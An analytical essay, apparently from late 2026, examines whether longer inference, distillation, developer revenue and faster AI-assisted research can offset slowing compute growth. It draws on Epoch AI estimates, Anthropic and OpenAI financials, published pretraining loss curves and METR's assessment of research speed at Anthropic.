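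In November Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. He guided the model, so the proof doesn't isolate the effect of inference. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that the ability behind such proofs doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. A proof checker can reject a bad idea using almost no time or money. A company testing a new drug or a business plan must wait months for results, and extra tokens do little to shorten the wait.

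### How long an expensive lead lasts

Capabilities that require a large budget today soon become cheap. In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5–10x a year, and in September it raised the estimate to about 13x. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 but 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3x in those eight months, or about 5x a year.

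Developers help lower prices by training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly and writing software that produces tokens more efficiently. Better chips also help. If a result costs M times the ordinary price and prices fall by a factor of d each year, it reaches the ordinary price after log(M) / log(d) years.

| Extra inference | At 5x a year | At 10x a year | At 13x a year |
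|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 100x | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 24,000x (Navier–Stokes against the other nine problems) | 6.3 years | 4.4 years | 3.9 years |

A customer who always spends 100 times the ordinary amount is therefore two to three years ahead at 5–10x a year, but their results don't improve any faster than everyone else's. Inference adds to the rate of progress only if the multiple keeps rising, for example from 100x to 200x and then to 400x. Chip supply and the cost of human labour limit how long that can go on. A larger but fixed budget would delay the drop in the yearly probability of AGI without making it smaller.

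Prices may fall more slowly after 2030, because some of the savings come from better chips and from imitating large models that keep improving. If prices halved each year, a 100-fold larger budget would give a lead of nearly seven years. This would make expensive inference more valuable to those who could afford it, but AI would take much longer to become cheap enough for everyone else.

Epoch AI warns that the measured price falls may be partly an artefact of benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them. Such models tend to be more brittle in other work, and below some size a model probably can't be a good general agent however it is trained. The estimates also vary enormously. For one broad index of AI performance, Ruiloba Portilla found a median fall of 73x a year and a weighted average of 32,000x, which dropped to 27x without one outlying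 group of results. At the slower rates that Epoch AI prefers, the lead from a given budget would last longer than the table shows.

### Training the next model on expensive answers

The gains from inference could accumulate if laboratories repeated with language models the loop that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero. Each new model would learn to produce its predecessor's best long-reasoned answers directly, which researchers call distillation, and would then think for a long time itself. If a is a model's ability with ordinary thinking, b the gain from each tenfold increase in inference, and r the share of that gain that survives distillation, then each round gives

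a_next = a + r × b × log₁₀(M)

Suppose b is 10 points per tenfold increase in inference, the laboratory always uses 100 times the ordinary amount, and distillation preserves half of the gain (r = 0.5). Longer thinking then adds 20 points, and the next model keeps 10 of them. That model can add another 20 by thinking longer. Ten such rounds raise ordinary ability by 100 points, whereas 100x inference without distillation would add 20 points once. Repeated distillation could soften the drop in the yearly probability of AGI, as long as b and r don't shrink from round to round.

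AlphaGo Zero shows that the process can work for many rounds. AlphaZero, its successor, did the same in chess, shogi and Go. These programs had two advantages that language models mostly lack. The rules determined who had won each game, so the training signal was always accurate. Each program also played against itself, so its opponent improved along with it and always posed problems of suitable difficulty.

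Researchers have demonstrated only parts of the process for language models. Developers already train small models on the reasoning of large ones, and RL with verifiable rewards resembles one round of the process, since it turns some of the gains from repeated sampling into better performance on a single attempt. Neither is evidence that a language model can improve by similar amounts over many rounds, as AlphaGo Zero did.

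Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are in place. Models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, so generating large amounts of reasoning takes less compute. This is weak evidence that laboratories use the loop, because small models are also cheaper to serve to customers. Newer models score higher at any given number of tokens, as they would if laboratories used the loop, but larger training runs and better algorithms would have the same effect.

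Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle in mathematics. At Binder's average of $110 each, 100,000 solutions would cost $11 million, which is little compared with what a leading laboratory spends on compute. Finding enough new problems of the right difficulty may be harder. OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026, but that is a small number of training examples. Easier problems are plentiful, but a model has little to learn from long answers to problems it already solves immediately.

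Model size may limit the process too. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which models can't learn rare and complex tasks, even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up their capacity. If models stopped growing along with pretraining budgets, each round of distillation might preserve less of what long reasoning had achieved.

Outside mathematics and programming, laboratories would also have to select good answers without a reliable way to check them. If they trained on the most common answer, the model in the earlier example would learn to always give the wrong answer it now gives 40% of the time. Human experts could grade the answers instead, but their time is expensive, and a project that takes months to complete may take months to judge.

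## Company accounts: does revenue pay for growing inference?

Someone has to pay for longer reasoning, whether it answers customers' questions or produces training data for the next model. In the optimistic view, customers will spend more as AI becomes more useful, and developers will use the money to buy more chips. In the third quarter of 2026, customers' payments covered almost all of Anthropic's costs but less than half of OpenAI's. But even a profitable developer can't give every task more inference if the number of tasks grows faster than its computing capacity.

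### Revenue growth and the autumn slowdown

Todd estimates for 80,000 Hours that frontier AI's annualized revenue is about $100 billion. This revenue grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion in under three years, and Todd thinks systems earning that much would probably be close to AGI.

Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and overtook it during the year, so their combined growth is a better guide to the whole industry than Anthropic's alone.

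OpenAI's growth then stalled. It ended November with $50 billion in annualised revenue, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Sources at the company blamed the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model and said customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI responded by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

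Anthropic's growth also slowed, but from a much higher rate. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7x a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competing models and expects growth to pick up again.

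If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat and Anthropic's kept growing 47% a quarter, their combined revenue would at first grow about 2.6x a year. That is less than half Todd's latest rate and slightly below the rate in 2024. But two months of flat revenue at one company are weak evidence of a lasting change, especially when a new model has just disappointed customers.

AI shares fell over the same period. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices don't reduce what customers pay, but they make it harder for a loss-making company to raise money. Landymore reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding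 round. Anthropic nevertheless raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering in history.

### What customers' payments cover

OpenAI still depends heavily on investors. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The table combines OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), with the operating loss that Landymore reports and the results in Anthropic's stock-market filing.

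| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating costs | $17.5 billion | about $23.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Revenue as a share of costs | 97% | about 43% |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was about two thirds of their spending. This comparison is rough because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its partners, while OpenAI normally doesn't.

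Anthropic's finances have improved very quickly. In December 2025 it was projecting a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for that year, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, as Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by October and still had $131 billion. Customers have therefore paid for most of its growth so far. (Its official net loss of about $80 billion for the half-year came mostly from an accounting rule about notes that convert into shares.)

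Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving those customers. Customers therefore paid more than five times what it cost to compute their answers. If compute were the only cost of serving them, the gross margin would be above 80%, but support and other costs would lower it. The surplus was large enough to pay for all of Anthropic's research compute.

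Tully puts Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute at about 0.7 in late 2025 and 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its third-quarter spending of nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, mentioned earlier, would lower the ratio to about 1.7. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

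*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss partly to $5 billion of compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

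Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, to secure cheaper compute. Rijo reports that the commitments run for two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's present rate of nearly $40 billion, but the payments could vary widely from year to year. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion of its contracts, so it will have to pay that amount even if its revenue disappoints.

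Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's expansion, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The accounts support this for Anthropic, but OpenAI, which has been one of the largest buyers of compute, is in a weaker position.

### Why customers stop paying for more thinking

More users lower the training cost per task, but not the inference cost per task. If a training run costs $1 billion and the model does a billion tasks, training costs $1 per task. If the model does ten billion tasks, that falls to 10 cents. But if each task also uses 50 cents' worth of inference, that cost stays the same however many users there are.

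Customers therefore have to decide for each task whether more thinking is worth its price. Suppose success on a task is worth V dollars and each tenfold increase in inference spending raises the chance of success by s. The customer does best to keep spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar of expected value, which happens at

best spending = V × s / ln(10) ≈ 0.43 × V × s

If success is worth $100 and s is 10 percentage points, the best amount to spend is $4.34. For a task worth $10,000, it is $434. But the customer can hire a person instead, and if someone would reliably do that task for $300, spending $434 on AI makes no sense.

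This formula does not include the price of tokens, so if tokens became ten times cheaper, the customer would still spend $4.34 on the first task but get ten times as many tokens. Cheaper inference therefore raises capability per task without raising revenue per task. For revenue to grow, customers have to bring more tasks or more valuable ones.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has so far grown faster than compute costs have fallen, so total spending has kept rising. Rijo reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900. These figures show that revenue rises with use, but not whether companies gave AI more tasks or bought more thinking for each one.

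Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut their AI use because of the cost. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* warns that usage-based revenue may not be durable. A customer can stop long-running agents immediately if their results disappoint, while a finished training run keeps its value for the developer.

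### More users or more thinking

New customers also compete with existing ones for chips. Suppose that in one year after 2030 the stock of chips grows 1.5x and better software lets each chip do 3x as much work. Developers then have 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times as much inference to divide among tasks, and

inference per task = 4.5 / growth in the number of tasks

| Growth in the number of tasks | Inference per task |
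|---|---|
| No growth | 4.5x |
| 2x | 2.25x |
| 4.5x | No change |
| 9x | Half as much |

Revenue could grow strongly in the last two cases without any task getting more thought.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity recently rose about as much in a year as in this example, so there is still rapid growth to share. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can supply is growing 3–4x a year, while demand is growing about 10x. Developers have to close that gap by raising prices, limiting use or letting models think less.

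A developer earns more by selling compute to a drug company for one $434 problem than by selling the same amount to a hundred people who would pay $1 each, so chips need not go to whoever brings the most tasks. Under a fixed monthly subscription, extra thinking raises the developer's costs but not its revenue, whereas a customer who pays by the token pays for it directly. The analyst in Morningstar's article expects subscriptions to disappear as Claude moves towards usage-based pricing. That change would favour longer thinking on the most valuable tasks.

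Even so, the gains would be modest compared with recent progress. As noted earlier, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that eight times more inference might double a model's time horizon on easily checked work. If the number of tasks doubles each year and inference per task grows 2.25x a year, an eightfold increase in inference per task would take about 2.6 years. By Todd's figure, time horizons have recently doubled every four months.

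The example may also overstate software progress, because algorithmic progress would probably slow along with chip supply. If software efficiency grew 2x instead of 3x, total inference would grow 3x, and doubling the number of tasks would leave each with 1.5x as much as before.

### Dividing compute between training and inference

Developers must also decide how much compute to use for serving customers. In *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued that they should use roughly similar amounts for training and inference if each can substitute for the other at about the same rate.

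A simple version of the argument shows why. Let T be the compute spent on training, i the inference per task and N the number of tasks. Suppose the quality of the answers depends on T × iᵃ, where a measures how well inference substitutes for training. The developer wants to reach a given quality with the least total compute, T + N × i. The cheapest combination is the one where

total inference / training = a

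If a = 1, a tenfold increase in inference per task can replace a tenfold increase in training, and the developer should spend equal amounts on both. A developer spending 1 unit on training and 9 on inference could double its training and halve its inference per task. Quality would stay the same, but total spending would fall from 10 units to 6.5.

Ruiloba Portilla's newer comparison suggested that replacing one order of magnitude of training takes about 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference. That puts *a* between 0.7 and 0.8 and the inference share at about 42–45%. The formula assumes this exchange rate holds over the whole range, but in practice more inference eventually stops helping.

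More users should lead to more training, because a better-trained model saves a little inference on every task, and the total saving grows with the number of tasks. If a = 1 and the number of tasks doubles, the cheapest way to keep the same quality is to use about 40% more training compute and about 30% less inference per task.

Anthropic's inference share is less than a third, which is lower than the formula suggests. One reason is that its research compute includes experiments, which the formula leaves out. Another is that a model trained this year will serve more customers next year. If total inference triples by then, a developer that wants this year's training compute to equal next year's inference compute would spend 75% of its current compute on training. If inference grows only 1.5x, the training share falls to 60%.

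Developers may therefore have reason to move some chips from training to serving customers when compute growth slows. In this example, a developer with a given amount of compute would cut its training compute by a fifth. The cut would happen only once, but just as pretraining was already slowing.

Competition to build better models could keep the training share high instead. In the compute forecast for AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading developer uses only about 20% of its compute for outside customers in 2027, while 35% goes to experiments and 20% to producing synthetic training data. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on its own split, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it proposes the split as a measure that would help the public follow AI development. If developers reported such figures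 regularly, outsiders could see whether growing use was adding to research compute or displacing it.

### How deployment could make the next model better

Profits provide the most direct link between customers and capability. After paying for their inference, Anthropic's customers left a surplus of more than $13 billion in the first half of 2026, about twice what it spent on research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt to estimate what such compute buys:

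speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same amount of labour, quadrupling research compute makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. Increasing compute by only 50% makes progress 1.2 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Profits can therefore speed up research, but only if the company can use them to get more chips. If the supply of chips is fixed in the short run, companies with more money mostly bid up the price. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter may be an early example.

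Developers can also use the same chips to serve customers and run RL, because most RL compute goes to generating attempts, which is ordinary inference. A developer needs enough chips for the busiest hours and can run RL on those that would otherwise be idle at night. If customers use 70% of capacity on average, this could make up to 30% available for RL. But once developers fill the idle hours, RL compute can grow this way only as fast as the number of chips.

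Long-term contracts could also delay a slowdown. If demand fell short of Anthropic's expectations, the company would still have to pay for much of the compute it had reserved, and could use it for RL or experiments. Its models might then keep improving for several years after revenue had stopped growing, while the company drew down its cash reserves. The industry as a whole would probably order fewer chips afterwards, so progress would still slow later.

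Customers also supply tasks, and Todd points out that developers can train the next model on those that agents complete successfully. A customer who accepts a contract draft, corrects a financial model or abandons a piece of code gives the developer feedback on work that has no answer key. This feedback could help with the messy, long-running work that RL with verifiable rewards handles badly, so it might do more for AGI than the same compute spent on mathematics. It is less reliable than a proof checker, though, because customers may accept mistakes they haven't noticed. Business customers also commonly forbid AI companies to train on their data, and businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's article.

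### Whether revenue can keep growing

Todd thinks revenue might grow enough to pay for the extra chip factories and power plants discussed earlier. Training runs a hundred times larger than those he expects for 2028 would require trillions of dollars of investment. On current trends, AI companies might earn that much within one to three years, but the factories would still take years to build.

Revenue could also keep growing for some time after the models stopped improving, which You and Bye expect because many companies have not yet adopted existing AI. They think that if combined revenue exceeded $300 billion by August 2027, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities then stopped advancing. Developers would most need money for chips during the slowdown, and continued adoption would provide it.

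Revenue can't keep growing at the present rate for long. You and Bye calculate that at 3x a year, it would equal the size of today's world economy in about six years. They consider whether the 2026 surge was a temporary effect of coding agents becoming good enough to use. After ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's revenue similarly grew more than tenfold in 2023, but growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Another surge might follow if AI learned to handle large projects or office work outside programming, but that would require better models.

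Todd describes how the process could fail. If AI remained poor at work that is hard to check, customers would eventually have few new tasks to pay for, and revenue would level off. Open models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up with the best commercial ones and reduce profit margins. Developers would have less money for research just as progress became more expensive.

Competition has had only a limited effect so far. China's six leading AI companies, several of which release open models, earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have risen by $6 billion without price cuts on new models and contractual discounts. OpenAI's stalled sales after GPT-6.2 suggest that customers pay for better models,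 so a general slowdown in training could reduce the revenue that is supposed to offset it by funding more inference.

If open models did catch up, customers could run them for little more than the cost of the chips and electricity, so they could afford more inference on each task. But the high margins that now pay for Anthropic's research would disappear. Inference could then keep growing for years while developers had less and less money to improve the models.

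## Laboratories' own records of pretraining and research speed

OpenAI and Anthropic published parts of their internal records in late 2026. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between 2023 and 2025, while RL drove its models' progress, but pretraining then began to improve much faster. This differs from the order assumed by most people who expect RL and inference to soften a slowdown, who usually think pretraining will fade first. METR also found that research at Anthropic had sped up. Better algorithms could therefore make pretraining more productive even on a fixed compute budget. But all these records come from a period when both companies were still adding chips rapidly.

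### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. He therefore thinks that pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the best guide to the pace of AI progress. On 22 November he published the loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

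Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The tester takes the probability p that it gave to the token that really came next, and averages over all n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.91, since e^−0.91 ≈ 0.40. The table applies this conversion to GPT-4.5's loss, given earlier, and to the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

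| | Loss | Equivalent probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses, with the slope changing in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new one.

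Scaling laws alone would not predict this. If compute multiplies at a steady pace, loss should fall at a steady or slowing rate, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss less as it approaches its minimum. Either OpenAI suddenly used much more compute, it used compute much better, or the measure is misleading.

The exact slope is uncertain because it depends on the few models that OpenAI has released since February. Cotra and Denain left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

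### Whether the measure exaggerates the change

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token covers more text, and an equally good model's loss per token rises by about 11%, such as from 0.80 to 0.89. This could have hidden some of the progress in 2024 and made the earlier line look too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

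Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact, because recent models train on more code and OpenAI measured their loss on code. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, and the results hardly changed with the kind of text. But OpenAI may have increased the share of code in its training data more than the developers of those models did.

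GPT-4.5 is another reason for caution, because it had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 but its loss was only 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. At that rate, lowering the loss from GPT-4.5's level to 0.76 would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI can't have increased its compute that much in less than two years. Better algorithms and data probably account for much of the fall, but GPT-4.5 may also have been an unusually inefficient model, or the code test may make its successors look better than they are.

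### Two years of research arriving at once

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks most of the jump has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. METR's line bends at almost exactly that date.

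On this account, OpenAI first fixed its problems with pretraining, then applied two years of improvements human researchers had already found. It also had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs used, so it could scale up pretraining several times in quick succession. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five to six months apart. The largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another big run or several overlapping ones. gw calls this the null hypothesis, against which any more dramatic explanation should be tested, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

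OpenAI's figures fit this explanation well. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although GPT-4.5 had already reached a lower loss in early 2025. OpenAI could therefore have lowered the loss sooner, but it kept building on GPT-4o because RL brought larger gains for less money. If several years of improvements arrived together, the average over the whole period reflects the underlying rate better than the slope since February does. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of about 0.06 a year.

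The fast fall in 2026 would then be a one-off catch-up, like the earlier growth of RL. Once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and its spare chips, OpenAI's pretraining compute can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, similar to those AI has brought about in mathematics.

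Neither explanation supports the idea that pretraining has run out of gains. The forecasts of a slowdown do not depend on that idea, since they concern how fast developers can add compute. But if pretraining still responds well to more compute and better methods, a developer loses more when its pretraining budget stops growing, and RL has more to replace.

### What loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on common loss limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 4 December Kaplan replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve. Anthropic measured it on different data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

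Anthropic's curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. So pretraining was still improving at both companies at the end of the year.

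Kaplan regards loss as a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it misses the gains from RL. According to oaoage's summary, developers can also shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test, and a limit based on it would push them towards RL, which could be more dangerous.

Ivanov gives an extreme example of how loosely loss and ability can be connected. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

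*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but that RL and other post-training put o3 22 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index. Frontier models' scores on Epoch AI's original version of the index have been rising by 16.6 points a year. If the two scales are similar, o3's lead equals about 16 months of frontier progress, yet OpenAI released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o.

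### Progress without better base models

Ivanov's data allow a more general estimate of what would happen if pretraining stopped improving. He fitted a formula to models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters:

capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models whose base models are equally good, was 6.9 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress did not depend on a lower pretraining loss (95% confidence interval 35–75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading laboratories.

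This is encouraging for RL and inference, but it probably overstates what they could do in the 2030s. Developers were expanding RL very quickly during those 18 months, and part of c reflects that catch-up. Makers of open models can also raise their scores by training on the answers of better commercial models, which the leading laboratories can't do. Finally, developers could keep adding chips for RL under a limit on loss, but not during a chip shortage.

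OpenAI's record in 2026 is harder to interpret because its models' loss began to fall seven times as fast, while their capability scores kept rising at the roughly constant rate that nostalgebraist found. In a short note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A capability score reflects both this skill and the quality of the base model, so a jump in either one may not produce a jump in the score.

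If better pretraining did add capability in 2026 and the overall pace stayed the same, RL must have been adding less than before, as one would expect towards the end of a catch-up. But the loss figures may also overstate how much the base models improved. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a fall of 0.028 in loss came with a gain of 10 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year from pretraining alone, more than three times the pace of the whole frontier.

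### Research speed at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access for its November assessment of Anthropic and took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data.

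METR used Anthropic's capability index to measure progress and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR estimates about 2x overall, but would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

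METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR is quite unsure of this split and thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic was only catching up on large-scale RL, as nostalgebraist suggests, that would be one such factor.

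Larger models may also explain part of the measured acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump would then be a one-off gain from a bigger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a jump with no acceleration afterwards, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

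Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, the part most relevant to a slowdown in compute.

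METR had some reason to be sceptical of Anthropic's public estimates, though in this case they were too low. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

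### Better algorithms on a flat budget

Faster research could offset a compute slowdown by producing better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for the same result. Such algorithms can apply to pretraining as well as to RL and inference. Scaling RL or lengthening reasoning, by contrast, uses more compute to get more out of a given base model.

Anthropic's low training compute totals suggest that better algorithms can already improve models a great deal without larger training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, expects that AI progress could speed up further as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much.

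Todd estimates that effective compute has grown twelvefold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of three. If compute grew only 1.5x a year, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of eight each year to keep up that pace (12 / 1.5 = 8). On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.9 times the old rate of algorithmic progress.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is about the same size, but it covers progress from all sources. If compute kept growing fourfold and all the acceleration came from algorithms, algorithmic progress would have had to speed up by more than 1.9 times, which would be more than enough to cancel the slowdown. This is the best case for the offset, and it assumes algorithmic progress would stay as fast with far fewer new chips.

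That assumption is doubtful, because Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. By Tadepalli's formula, a fourfold increase in research compute would by itself make software progress 1.9 times as fast. So growing compute may have caused much of the acceleration that METR attributes mainly to AI. If research compute levelled off, progress would slow as new ideas became harder to find, though it would not immediately return to its old speed.

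AI agents that write code, design experiments or analyse results use inference, which takes chips that could otherwise serve customers or run the experiments. The offset to the slowdown therefore comes partly from inference scaling and depends on the same supply of chips. In METR's NanoGPT test, the experiments usually cost far more than the agents' tokens, so cheaper agents would not save much.

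Some algorithms also improve training efficiency more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ calculations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a developer's training runs stopped growing, the benefits of these algorithms would stop increasing.

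How much of past progress would disappear depends on how a company measures it. If it compares today's algorithms with those of several years ago at today's scale, the result includes benefits that came only with larger runs. Comparisons every few months largely avoid this, because the scale barely changes in between. Davidson guesses that companies compare this often, so he expects only a small effect, and he wants them to publish the data needed to check. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of time, which would show directly how much of the fall in 2026 came from algorithms and how much from larger runs.

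The records so far cover about a year of faster progress at Anthropic and nine months of faster-falling loss at OpenAI. The world's AI compute was still roughly tripling each year, so the records can't show whether AI-assisted research would continue at this speed after chip growth slowed to 1.5x a year.

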